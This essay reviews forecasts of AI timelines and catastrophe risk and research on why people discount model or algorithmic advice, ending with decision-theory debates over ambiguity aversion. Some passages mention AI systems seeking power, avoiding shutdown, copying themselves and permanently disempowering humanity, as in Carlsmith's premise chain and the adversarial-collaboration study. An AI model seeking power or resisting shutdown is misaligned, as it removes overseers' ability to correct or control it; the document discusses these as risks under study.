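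AI Futures acknowledged in August that its authors might have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed. They tried to choose inputs before seeing the results, except that Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs. Agreement between several methods is therefore a weaker reason for extra confidence, because a person who sets the inputs for all three can bring the same optimism or caution to each.

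Outsiders sometimes confuse the two kinds of date. When the new model came out, several newspapers reported its default forecast as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's inputs and was labelled as such on the website. Some also compared the year the authors had once considered most likely with a new median, which exaggerated how far the authors had changed their minds.

### When the evidence falls outside the model's range

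In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

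The authors kept the model but discarded every simulation that did not match the 1.7 figure. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid 2027 to mid 2028. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo's version had given only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

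Filtering is the right way to learn from evidence if the model's structure is sound and only its inputs are uncertain. But when so few simulations match, the new median depends on a small set of runs with unusual inputs, which the modellers had thought about least. The evidence might equally mean that the model's equations are wrong. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations of this kind and reached no firm conclusion.

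The episode also weakens a common reason for adjusting a model. Lifland and Halstead had both moved their forecasts for the automated coder later to allow for unknown errors. If a superhuman researcher does arrive in 2027, those errors were in the opposite direction. Even the December 2028 date from the group's earlier model will have been too late for its coding milestone, and Lifland's move to 2030 will have made his forecast less accurate.

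Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. He had largely endorsed METR's findings when they came out but grew less comfortable as he thought about them. His main argument is that METR's report on one company's research speed is evidence only about the automation of AI research, and has no bearing on the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. People who expect slow progress usually doubt that step because it may need data from fields where collection is slow. He also thinks computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

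The objection is about what the evidence covers and has little to do with unknown odds. Someone can accept METR's figure in full, along with the model's path to a superhuman researcher, and still reject the model's forecast for everything after that. The dispute also shows how readily the authors gave up their own earlier numbers. If they had been strongly attached to their own judgement, they would have doubted METR's report first.

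None of this measures felt competence, because nobody asked the authors how knowledgeable they felt about each part of the forecast. They are experts on both the model and AI progress, so feeling competent could lead them to trust either the model or their intuition. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on the speed of progress after the automated coder, a process he called poorly understood. That resembles what the competence hypothesis predicts, but it could just as well be a sound judgement about where the model is weak.

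### A chain of premises

Models of how fast AI improves do not give the probability of a disaster. The best-known attempt to calculate one is a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he made public in 2021. It concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the world well enough to carry them out. Carlsmith broke the danger into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

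| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building ones that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Their power grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
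| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities for his premises is about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, since few people who follow AI today would give the first premise a 35% chance of being false. Raising that premise's probability alone to 100% brings the product to about 8%.

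Critics of estimates that multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps often point out that people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, and that small hesitations compound. If six steps each deserve 90%, the product is 53%. A cautious reader who gives each of them 70% gets 12%, although no single answer looks unreasonable. A chain also counts only one route to disaster, so the true total can be higher even if every step's probability is right.

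In 2023 a group of superforecasters rated each of Carlsmith's premises and also estimated the overall risk directly. They were less worried than he was. The product of a forecaster's premise ratings is comparable to a model's output, and the direct estimate to an all-things-considered estimate. If the two differ, the forecaster either sees something the premises leave out or does not trust the multiplication.

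Forecasters' direct estimates have to be compared with their models person by person, because group medians can show a gap where none exists. Suppose three forecasters rate two premises. One gives 10% and 90%, another 50% and 10%, and the last 90% and 50%. The median for each premise is 50%, and multiplying the medians gives 25%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 5% and 45%, with a median of 9%. If all three gave their own product as their direct estimate, each would be consistent with their own model, but the median direct estimate would still be 9%, well below the 25% from multiplying the medians.

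The superforecasters' record is a kind of expertise, but the exercise did not measure how competent they felt on AI. It therefore cannot show whether that feeling affected how they treated the chain.

### Sceptics and concerned experts

In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk to find out why they disagreed, a method called adversarial collaboration. The concerned participants were all specialists in the subject, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The two groups read each other's arguments, debated them and searched for questions whose answers would change their minds. The results appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

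After weeks of this work, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had barely changed among the sceptics:

| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

In percentage points, the concerned group moved about a fifth of the way to the sceptics' estimate, while the sceptics moved less than a thousandth of the way to the concerned group's. Relative to its starting estimate, however, each group moved by a fifth, the sceptics upward and the concerned group downward. The better measure depends on how the estimates will be used. Percentage points matter to a government that multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, and on that measure the sceptics gave the specialists' view almost no weight.

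The organisers found evidence against the simplest explanations for the disagreement, that participants had not made an effort or had not understood the other side. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. The participants looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closest together. One of the best was whether outside evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, roughly one percentage point out of 20.

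When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, including a major fall in population or in human wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon such harm could come. The groups also differed in their general outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought a claim of catastrophe within the century needed very strong evidence.

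A starting point like that is hard to shift with a model of AI, because it determines how much weight any such model should get. The starting point can also be wrong. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress over a recent 18-month period by more than AI experts did (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). But those forecasts were about the speed of progress, and a person can expect rapid progress and still think a catastrophe unlikely. Even the specialists on the 2026 panel put the chance of a mass-casualty catastrophe by 2100 at 10% in the rapid scenario.

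The groups differed in both opinion and expertise, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. It also did not isolate felt competence. It tested persuasion by people, and participants might have reacted differently to a model they could take apart and rerun.

### Familiarity and self-rated expertise

In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with concepts like this one. Field found two broad outlooks among the experts, that AI is a controllable tool and that it is an uncontrollable agent.

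Field's survey measured familiarity with AI safety concepts, which is one part of expertise and quite different from felt competence. An engineer who has trained AI systems for ten years may feel highly competent to judge their dangers without having heard of instrumental convergence. If such people trust their own judgement because they feel at home with the technology, the competence hypothesis would predict the link the survey found between familiarity and concern. But the same link would appear if worried people read more about safety, or if the arguments persuade many of those who read them. Respondents did not choose between their own view and a model's, so the survey does not show which of these three explanations is right.

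Kestin and Soares's March 2026 study of the Harvard event comes closest to measuring felt competence. The 89 attendees estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after the event, and rated their own knowledge of the subject. Their estimates rose by 6 percentage points on average. None of the ten self-rated experts raised their estimates, whereas 60% of those with little prior knowledge did.

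So large a contrast is unlikely to be due to chance. If each self-rated expert had also had a 60% chance of moving up, the probability that none of the ten would do so would have been about 1 in 10,000. But ten people are too few to show that experts never move up. Even if 26% of all such experts did, about one in every twenty groups of ten would include none who moved up.

The audience had chosen to come, and the speaker, Soares, was one of the study's two authors. This made it easy for attendees to guess the answer he hoped for and gave him a stake in the result. Novices may be more inclined than experts to give a speaker the answer he wants.

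A self-rating measures how knowledgeable someone feels, so on its own it can't show whether they are expert. The ten may have resisted because they trusted their own judgement, or because they had already heard every argument and allowed for it. In the second case they would be right not to move, since an argument they had already counted gives no reason to change a probability.

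## Is felt competence the cause, or do other explanations fit as well?

Felt competence can explain why people stay close to their own view of AI risk, but several other explanations fit much the same behaviour, and no experiment on AI risk has distinguished between them. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which students or online volunteers estimated things like historical dates, airline traffic and a stranger's weight. A few recent studies concern advice from AI systems, and one informal poll was about AI risk itself.

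### How far people move

Most of these studies use the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it scores 1. A score of 0.5 means splitting the difference.

The measured weight a person gives to a probability estimate depends on the scale. Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI disaster at 1%, sees a model's estimate of 10% and revises hers to 2.5%. She has moved 1.5 of the 9 percentage points between the two estimates, a weight of 0.17. In odds, she has moved from 1:99 to 1:39, and the model's estimate is 1:9. The natural logarithms of these odds are −4.60, −3.66 and −2.20, so on the log-odds scale she has moved 0.93 of 2.40, a weight of 0.39.

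Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, multiplies a person's odds by a factor that expresses how strong the evidence is, so the log-odds scale shows how much weight she gave the model as evidence. The probability scale shows how much her expected loss has changed, which is what a budget depends on. If she had moved halfway, she would have ended at 5.5% on the probability scale and 3.2% on the log-odds scale. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration covered less than a thousandth of the distance in percentage points, but about 3% of it in log-odds.

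### Reasons close at hand

People know why they hold their own opinion but usually can't see why an adviser holds a different one. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, argued that this is why people give advice too little weight. On this account, people can underweight advice without feeling expert.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw another student's estimate for each event and could revise their own, with a small bonus for accuracy. The average weight of advice was 0.27, although the advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised. The best average weight, calculated from the true dates, would have been 0.44.

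The students whose first answers were more accurate gave advice a weight of 0.20, against 0.33 for the others. Yaniv attributes this to the more accurate students being able to recall more evidence for their own answers. The competence hypothesis could also account for the result, since people who know more usually feel that they know more. Yaniv grouped the students by accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether recalled evidence or felt competence mattered.

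In a second experiment, the more knowledgeable students also gave less weight to advice far from their own answer (0.17) than to advice near it (0.33). The less knowledgeable students gave about half the weight to advice at any distance. If AI experts behave like the first group, a model's 10% risk estimate will get the least weight from the experts whose own estimates are furthest from it.

People may also think their own estimate is the more objective one. Liberman (2011) found that the more strongly members of a pair believed this, the less weight they gave their partner's estimate. The effect was smaller when they had to compare the objectivity of the two estimates before revising their own.

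### Distrust of algorithms

A reader might discount a model because it is a model, whatever the reader knows about the subject. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in five studies. In the first, 361 people used application files to forecast how well business students had done. Some first made 15 practice forecasts, some watched a statistical model make them, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay in a final round would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

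The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's, but people who had seen them were less likely to choose the model. Their confidence in it was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 among people who had not seen it perform. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

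Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In a task about ranking American states by number of airline passengers, people with no experience of the model expected it to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got six.

Pride in one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. However, people chose the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own. Another of the studies gives some support to felt competence. Dietvorst and colleagues gave one group an easier target than the others, paying them for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. This group was more confident than the others in its own forecasts, equally confident in the model's, and less likely to choose the model.

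Readers can see when models of AI progress are wrong, because the events they predict may arrive sooner or later than the dates given, but they can't yet check models of catastrophe by 2100 this way. If visible error puts people off, we would expect readers to judge models of AI progress more harshly, even though those are the ones that can improve from feedback.

### Experts who take little advice from anyone

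Other experiments found the opposite of algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Those who thought it came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, and those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30. The two lines of research are compatible, because these participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also describes the wider evidence as mixed, and reports that people rely more on systems they have been told, or have seen, are accurate.

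Another of these experiments casts some doubt on Yaniv's account. Participants chose whose estimate of a state's airline traffic would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. They chose before seeing any facts about the state, so they did not yet have reasons of their own to overweight. Something more general, perhaps overconfidence or a wish to decide for oneself, accounts for the difference.

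The study closest to AI policy compared 301 online volunteers with 70 American national security professionals. Both groups guessed a weight from a photograph and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017. The volunteers relied more on advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals relied little on any advice, and were less accurate than the volunteers when the advice had that label.

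Logg and colleagues attribute this to expertise, and felt competence is an obvious explanation. But their main test combined all four tasks, including guessing a stranger's weight, which a security career doesn't help with. The professionals may simply have had a habit of sticking to their first answer. They also differed from the volunteers in age, sex and many other ways. The accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was poor. It put the chance of sanctions over a cyber attack at 12%, and the sanctions were then imposed.

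### A well-founded prior

Giving a model little weight can be correct. If the woman who started at 1% had five times as much evidence for her estimate as the model provides, she should have ended at (5 × 1% + 1 × 10%)/6 = 2.5%, which is where she did end. Her weight of 0.17 on the model is a mistake only if she had less evidence than that. Most studies of AI risk record people's starting estimates but not their reasons for them.

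A strong prior can also separate belief from action in a way that looks like discounting in choice. Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2025), in *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report*, worked through an example from climate policy. It concerns the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles, *T*. They assume that an official's willingness to pay to prevent climate damage rises with the average value of *T*²:

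average of *T*² = (average of *T*)² + variance of *T*

The official starts with an average of 2°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, so the average of *T*² is 4 + 4 = 8. The official then reads a report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and applies Bayes' theorem without error. The two most recent reports have different effects:

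| Official's view | Expected warming | Chance of more than 6°C | Average of *T*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 2.0°C | 4.1% | 8.0 |
| After the 2013 report | 2.5°C | 1.7% | 7.6 |
| After the 2021 report | 3.1°C | 0.1% | 10.1 |

After the 2013 report, the official expects more warming on average but is willing to pay slightly less to prevent it, because the report's lower probability of extreme warming outweighs its higher average. This happens without the official distrusting the experts or disliking unknown odds.

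Freeman and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for the results of a 2016 experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov. People who learned of the scientific consensus became more likely to say that humans cause climate change, but no more willing to donate money to combat it. Deryugina and Shurchkov had listed strong priors as one possible explanation, along with others such as self-justification and partisan bias. The calculation shows that a rational official could behave this way, but not that any official does.

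### Position and blame

Officials may believe a model without saying so, as the climate negotiators in Paris may have done. They may also want to avoid blame, as Heath and Tversky's account suggests.

The wish to justify a decision to others can make people either more or less willing to cite advice. Yaniv cites research in which accountants sought advice on complex audits partly because it helped them justify their decisions. Work cited by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people judge professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a person. An official who expects such criticism may keep quiet about a model that influenced the decision, while one who expects a model to help justify the decision may cite it even if it had no influence.

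Yaniv doubts that self-serving motives explain the results with historical dates. A student who only wanted to protect their self-image would not have given advice more weight when they knew less. But the students answered privately on a computer and represented no institution, so the argument doesn't extend to ministers or company executives.

### Having no probability to move

All the explanations so far assume that people have a probability in mind. Some observers doubt that machine learning researchers do. In a 2022 survey, 48% of researchers who had recently published at two leading conferences gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. Few of them seemed to act as if they believed it. They might have believed their estimates but given them less weight when making decisions. Or they might have written a number only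 because the survey asked for one, and would not take extinction seriously as a possibility until they saw more direct evidence. Only about 17% of those invited to the survey replied, so the answers may not represent the field.

A poll by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, shows how unstable estimates of AI risk can be. The group asked about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, how likely advanced AI was to cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each person then read one of 11 arguments and answered again.

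In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimate after reading an argument for AI risk, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. The organisers think the counterarguments shown with each argument caused the drop. In the main round, without counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3 points.

One of the 11 arguments was a control that claimed only that AI would contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was among the worst at raising estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

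The answer format also affected the estimates. People who chose between buttons for probability ranges gave substantially lower first estimates than those who typed a figure or moved a slider. The organisers suspect that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1% to 5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Slider users changed their answers most, in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same point twice. A weight of advice calculated from these answers would have included some of that random variation as a response to the argument.

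Some participants may have had good reason to lower their estimates. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, and one reader noticed that it implied an expert figure of about 5%. The median participant had started at 11%, so moving towards the experts would have meant lowering that estimate. The poll was informal, and its organisers did not check the data carefully.

People who would otherwise decline to answer a question can still be swayed by advice. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could decline to answer factual questions. In one comparison without money at stake, 17% of people without AI advice declined, compared with about 1% of those who could ask for it. The advice was wrong, and correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. A reader with no probability of their own might therefore adopt a model's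 figure whole rather than discount it.

### Ambiguity and advice from AI

Hitsuwari and Takano (2025), in *Associating attitudes towards AI and ambiguity*, surveyed 554 people in Japan about their attitudes to ambiguity and AI. Those who were uncomfortable with ambiguity feared AI more, and those who liked complexity and novelty accepted it more. People who preferred absolute answers scored higher on both fear and acceptance. The survey measured feelings about AI in general, and a correlation can't show that discomfort with ambiguity causes the fear. If it does, ambiguity would make people take AI risk more seriously, as the worst-case rule does.

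Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, gave 240 people an AI system's predictions of health insurance costs. Those who were also told how uncertain the predictions were relied on them less. Uncertainty from randomness in the data lowered reliance more than uncertainty from gaps in the system's knowledge. Ambiguity aversion would suggest the reverse, because randomness is closer to known odds and gaps in knowledge are closer to unknown odds. The participants may have thought randomness could never be fixed, or found it easier to understand.

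A more direct test has been registered but not yet run. In *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, Nguyen (2026) plans to have 300 people estimate the calories in photographed meals, see an AI system's estimate and revise their own. One group will read that the system was accurate in 80 of 100 cases, and another that it was accurate in 65 to 95 of 100, a range centered on 80. Everyone will also choose between an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds. If ambiguity aversion explains reluctance to use the advice, people who avoid the unknown urn should give the advice less weight when they read the range, and people who prefer that urn should give it more.

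The trial was registered in August 2026 with an end date of 31 December, and the registration includes no results. Nguyen acknowledges that the sample is large enough to detect the predicted pattern but too small to rule it out. The trial also doesn't vary how knowledgeable people feel, so it can test ambiguity aversion but not the competence hypothesis.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

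A larger version of that design, with questions about AI, could test the rival explanations together. Suppose 800 people, half of them specialists in AI, forecast events that will be settled within six months, such as whether an AI-assisted attack will close a hospital. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Everyone takes the same short test of what they know about AI, followed by a quiz that is easy for half of them and hard for the rest. The quiz changes how knowledgeable people feel and leaves their knowledge much the same. They then rate that feeling.
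2. Each person gives a probability for every event, and a few days later gives it again in a different format.
3. They see a model's forecast, which half receive as 10% and half as a range of 5% to 15%.
4. Half read that the model has beaten professional forecasters in the past, and half that it has done worse. To avoid deception, the researchers would use two real models that agree on these events.
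5. Half learn that they will have to explain a wrong forecast to colleagues, and half that the model's builders will.
6. Everyone gives a final probability and then ranks three bets they consider equally likely to win: one on their own prediction, one on the model's and a lottery.

A small extra group would see the same 10% attributed to a panel of people. A few questions outside AI, with equally good advice, would show whether specialists ignore advice on every subject. An urn test like Nguyen's would measure attitudes to ambiguity.

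The final probabilities would show discounting in belief, and the bets would show any preference beyond that. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Explanation | Weight in the final probability | Ranking of the bets |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion | About the same for 10% and for the range | The range pushes the model below the lottery, mainly for people who avoid the unknown urn |
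| Felt competence | May fall after the easy quiz | The easy quiz moves people's own prediction above the lottery |
| One's own reasons | Lower for people who know more, whatever the quiz | No preference |
| Distrust of algorithms | Lower for the model than for the panel, even with a good record | The model ranks low |
| Experts' neglect of advice | Low for specialists on every subject | No preference |
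| Well-founded prior | Higher for the model with the better record; unaffected by the quiz or blame | No preference |
| Fear of blame | Depends on who must explain a mistake | Depends on who must explain a mistake |
| No stable probability | Erratic, since first estimates change with the format | Erratic |

The four two-way splits give 16 combinations with 50 people in each. Because everyone takes part in all four splits, each split compares 400 people with the other 400. Effects that appear only in some people, such as those who avoid the unknown urn, would be harder to detect.

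More than one explanation may hold. If the easy quiz lowers the weight people give to the model's advice and the better record raises it, people are responding both to how competent they feel and to how good the model is. The sizes of the two effects would show which matters more.

The hospital questions can be answered within months, unlike a forecast of catastrophe by 2100. People may stick to their own view more firmly when nobody will ever check it, or less firmly because they can't get credit for being right. Adding one question about catastrophe, with no bet attached, would show whether the final probabilities follow the same pattern there.

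## Is it rational to treat unknown odds differently from known ones?

Decision theorists disagree, depending on which of two faults they consider worse. People who dislike unknown odds may abandon their own plans or turn down free information, while those who treat all odds alike have to act on precise probabilities that their evidence may not support. Whether it is rational to prefer one's own judgement at equal odds is a separate question, and depends mainly on who bears the consequences.

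The arguments mostly concern imaginary bets, and the one experiment used urns, so none of the evidence involves AI. Both sides accept a test of rationality that *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) takes from Gilboa and Schmeidler. Under this test, a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after seeing an analysis of it that adds no new facts.

### The sure-thing principle

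The argument for Savage's sure-thing principle can be shown with two bets that pay the same if it rains. If a woman would prefer one of them knowing it would stay dry, she can safely choose that bet without knowing the weather. If it stays dry, she has the bet she prefers, and if it rains, her choice makes no difference. According to Ellsberg, Savage knew of hardly any other principle of choice that people accept so readily.

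It is easy to see how the usual choices break the principle in Ellsberg's three-colour urn, where yellow pays the same under both bets in each pair. It is harder to see with two urns. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, show it by listing every pair of balls that the two urns could produce:

| Bet | Known black, unknown black | Known black, unknown red | Known red, unknown black | Known red, unknown red |
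|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black from the known urn | Wins | Wins | Loses | Loses |
| Red from the unknown urn | Loses | Wins | Loses | Wins |
| Black from the unknown urn | Wins | Loses | Wins | Loses |
| Red from the known urn | Loses | Loses | Wins | Wins |

When the two balls differ in colour, a bet on black from the known urn and a bet on red from the unknown urn either both win or both lose, so by the principle those cases should not affect the choice between them. Swapping wins and losses in just those cases turns the first bet into a bet on black from the unknown urn and the second into a bet on red from the known urn. To be consistent with the principle, someone who prefers the first bet to the second must also prefer black from the unknown urn to red from the known urn. Ellsberg's typical player prefers the known urn both times, which violates the principle.

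Gilboa and colleagues doubt that this should trouble the player much. She draws from only one urn, so she will never find out whether the two balls differed in colour. The argument also requires her to rank 16 conceivable bets when only four are on offer. In the three-colour urn, everybody can see whether the ball is yellow, so the principle is more compelling there. The economist Ken Binmore (2017) and a co-author compare the principle to Euclid's parallel postulate and question whether axioms that work well in one kind of environment must hold in all.

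### Raiffa's coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa answered Ellsberg in 1961 with an argument about a coin toss. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, use a version in which the player can bet on drawing white from an urn of 49 white balls and 51 red ones. Alternatively, the player can bet on either colour from an urn of 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. Many people bet on white, which has a 49% chance of winning.

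Raiffa's advice is to flip a fair coin and bet on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If *g* is the unknown share of green balls, then

chance of winning = ½ × *g* + ½ × (1 − *g*) = ½

Flipping a coin to choose the colour gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, which beats the 49% chance for white. Anyone who pays extra for known odds of one half is paying for something a coin provides free. Ellsberg did not let his players choose both the urn and the colour, and he remarked that otherwise they could flip a coin to pick the colour. He also reported Raiffa's view that people who break Savage's axioms may just need more practice in following them.

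The difficulty comes after the coin has landed. A player who gets heads holds a bet on green, whose odds are unknown. If she dislikes unknown odds, she will want to keep flipping, so the coin helps only if she can commit to the result. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) describes one way to make this objection precise, which is to assume that people don't change their beliefs about the urn when they learn something unrelated to it, such as how a coin fell. The same paper shows that an employer can use vague contract terms to take advantage of an ambiguity-averse worker, but only if the worker can't choose at random.

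Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether explaining the argument changes what people choose. Each of 364 people made a single choice. For some of them, the list of bets included the coin flip, which the experimenters would carry out after drawing the balls, so the player could not back out. Some people also watched short videos, one explaining that the coin wins half the time whichever ball comes out, and the other explaining that nobody can state the odds once the coin has landed.

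| Videos watched | Bet on white, coin not on the list | Bet on white, coin on the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% |
| The case for the coin | 27% | 29% |
| Both | 58% | 23% |

Among people who watched both videos, the gap between 58% and 23% is too large to be chance, although the researchers decided to test it only after seeing the data. The differences from the groups that saw no videos are less certain. The results suggest that many people misunderstood the bets at first, and that a fuller explanation did not stop them disliking unknown odds. The explanation made them less likely to bet on white, but only when the list included a better option. Even then, 23% still bet on white, which neither Savage's theory nor standard theories of ambiguity aversion can justify.

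Raiffa's argument also requires two opposite bets on equal terms, which policymakers rarely have. In the earlier example of an AI precaution, the expected loss ranged from 1 to 10 units without the precaution and from 3.5 to 8 with it. If a government flipped a coin between the two options, the expected loss would range from 2.25 to 9. The odds would still be unknown, and the highest expected loss would be greater than with the precaution.

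### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein published their paper the following year as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). Their main argument is that ambiguity aversion looks reasonable in a single choice and much less so in a series of choices. They use an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and 80 are red or yellow in an unknown mixture. Suppose a player who follows the worst-case rule can choose between two tickets, each of which pays $10 if it wins:

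- "Red or yellow" wins with 80 of the 120 balls whatever the mixture, so she values it at $6.67.
- "Black or yellow" wins with only 40 balls if none are yellow, so she values it at $3.33.

She prefers "red or yellow". Suppose somebody offers to tell her for free, before she chooses, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both tickets win. If it isn't, she has to choose between black and red. As far as she knows, the 80 balls could all be red or all be yellow, so the chance that the ball is black would then be between 1/3 and 1, and the chance that it is red between 0 and 2/3. By her rule, a bet on black is worth $3.33 and a bet on red is worth nothing, so she would bet on black.

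If she accepts the offer, she will therefore win whenever the ball is black or yellow, which she values at $3.33 today. If she refuses it, she can keep a ticket she values at $6.67. A player who foresees this will turn the information down, and would even pay up to $3.33 to avoid it. Someone with a single probability for each colour never loses by learning more before choosing.

A player who doesn't foresee her change of mind can do worse. Suppose she owns a bet on "black or yellow" and can pay 50 cents for the right to choose between black and red after hearing whether the ball is yellow. She pays because she plans to choose red, but when the ball turns out not to be yellow, she chooses black. Whichever ball comes out, she ends up 50 cents worse off than if she had kept her original bet.

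She could avoid both problems by keeping to her plan whatever she learns, but then money she has already spent affects what she does. Suppose that bets on black or red normally lose if the ball is yellow, and that she can pay in advance to make her bet win on yellow as well. If this costs $3, she pays, and when she hears that the ball isn't yellow, she follows her plan and bets on red. If it costs $4, she doesn't pay, and after the same news she bets on black. Yet once she knows the ball isn't yellow, whether she paid has no bearing on which bet is better.

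Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the examples but does not think they discredit ambiguity aversion. A theory can fully meet any two of these conditions, but not all three: it allows any attitude to ambiguity, people consider only what can still happen, and people carry out their plans. The player who refuses information gives up the third, since she can't rely on herself to carry out her plan, while the player who keeps to her plan gives up the second by letting past spending influence her.

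On this view, the player refuses the information because accepting it means choosing later, when her preferences will have changed, and not because she dislikes information. If she could sign a binding order in advance to bet on red unless the ball is yellow, hearing the news would do her no harm, and in some cases she would want to hear it. Siniscalchi changes the example so that, without the news, she can bet only on "black or yellow" or on red alone, and her best option is worth $3.33 to her. With the news and a binding order, she can win on both red and yellow, which she values at $6.67. Without the order, she would switch to black again, and the news would be worth nothing to her.

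Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated this defence. They think it makes sense to commit in advance against an opponent or an addiction, but not against one's own way of thinking about an urn, which one is free to revise. Siniscalchi replies that the player has already had time to revise it. He argues that if she still prefers black after hearing the news, the demand for consistency over time expresses the critics' taste and is not a rule of reason. His reply shows that her behaviour is coherent, but not that most people would be content with it after an explanation. The experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues did not test this, because each person made only one choice.

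Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why people might dislike unknown odds. In daily life, somebody else can often rig the odds, so people are right to be wary of a bet on an urn that a stranger has filled. They may carry this habit over to experiments where nobody can cheat them. If so, the same caution is justified when the person who supplies the odds gains from the choice, and mistaken when nobody does.

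*Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* argues that many of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objections don't apply to newer models of ambiguity aversion. It also argues that urns are not the best setting for understanding why reasonable people might care about ambiguity.

### When the evidence supports no single probability

Gilboa and colleagues make their case with examples in which any precise probability would be made up. Suppose a poster announces a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites", and you have never heard either word. What is the probability that all cydophines are abordites? One half might seem neutral, but so might a quarter, if you treat four possibilities as equally likely, since either group could contain the other, they could overlap, or they could have nothing in common. Nothing favours either answer, and Gilboa and colleagues think it is irrational to choose one and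 insist on it.

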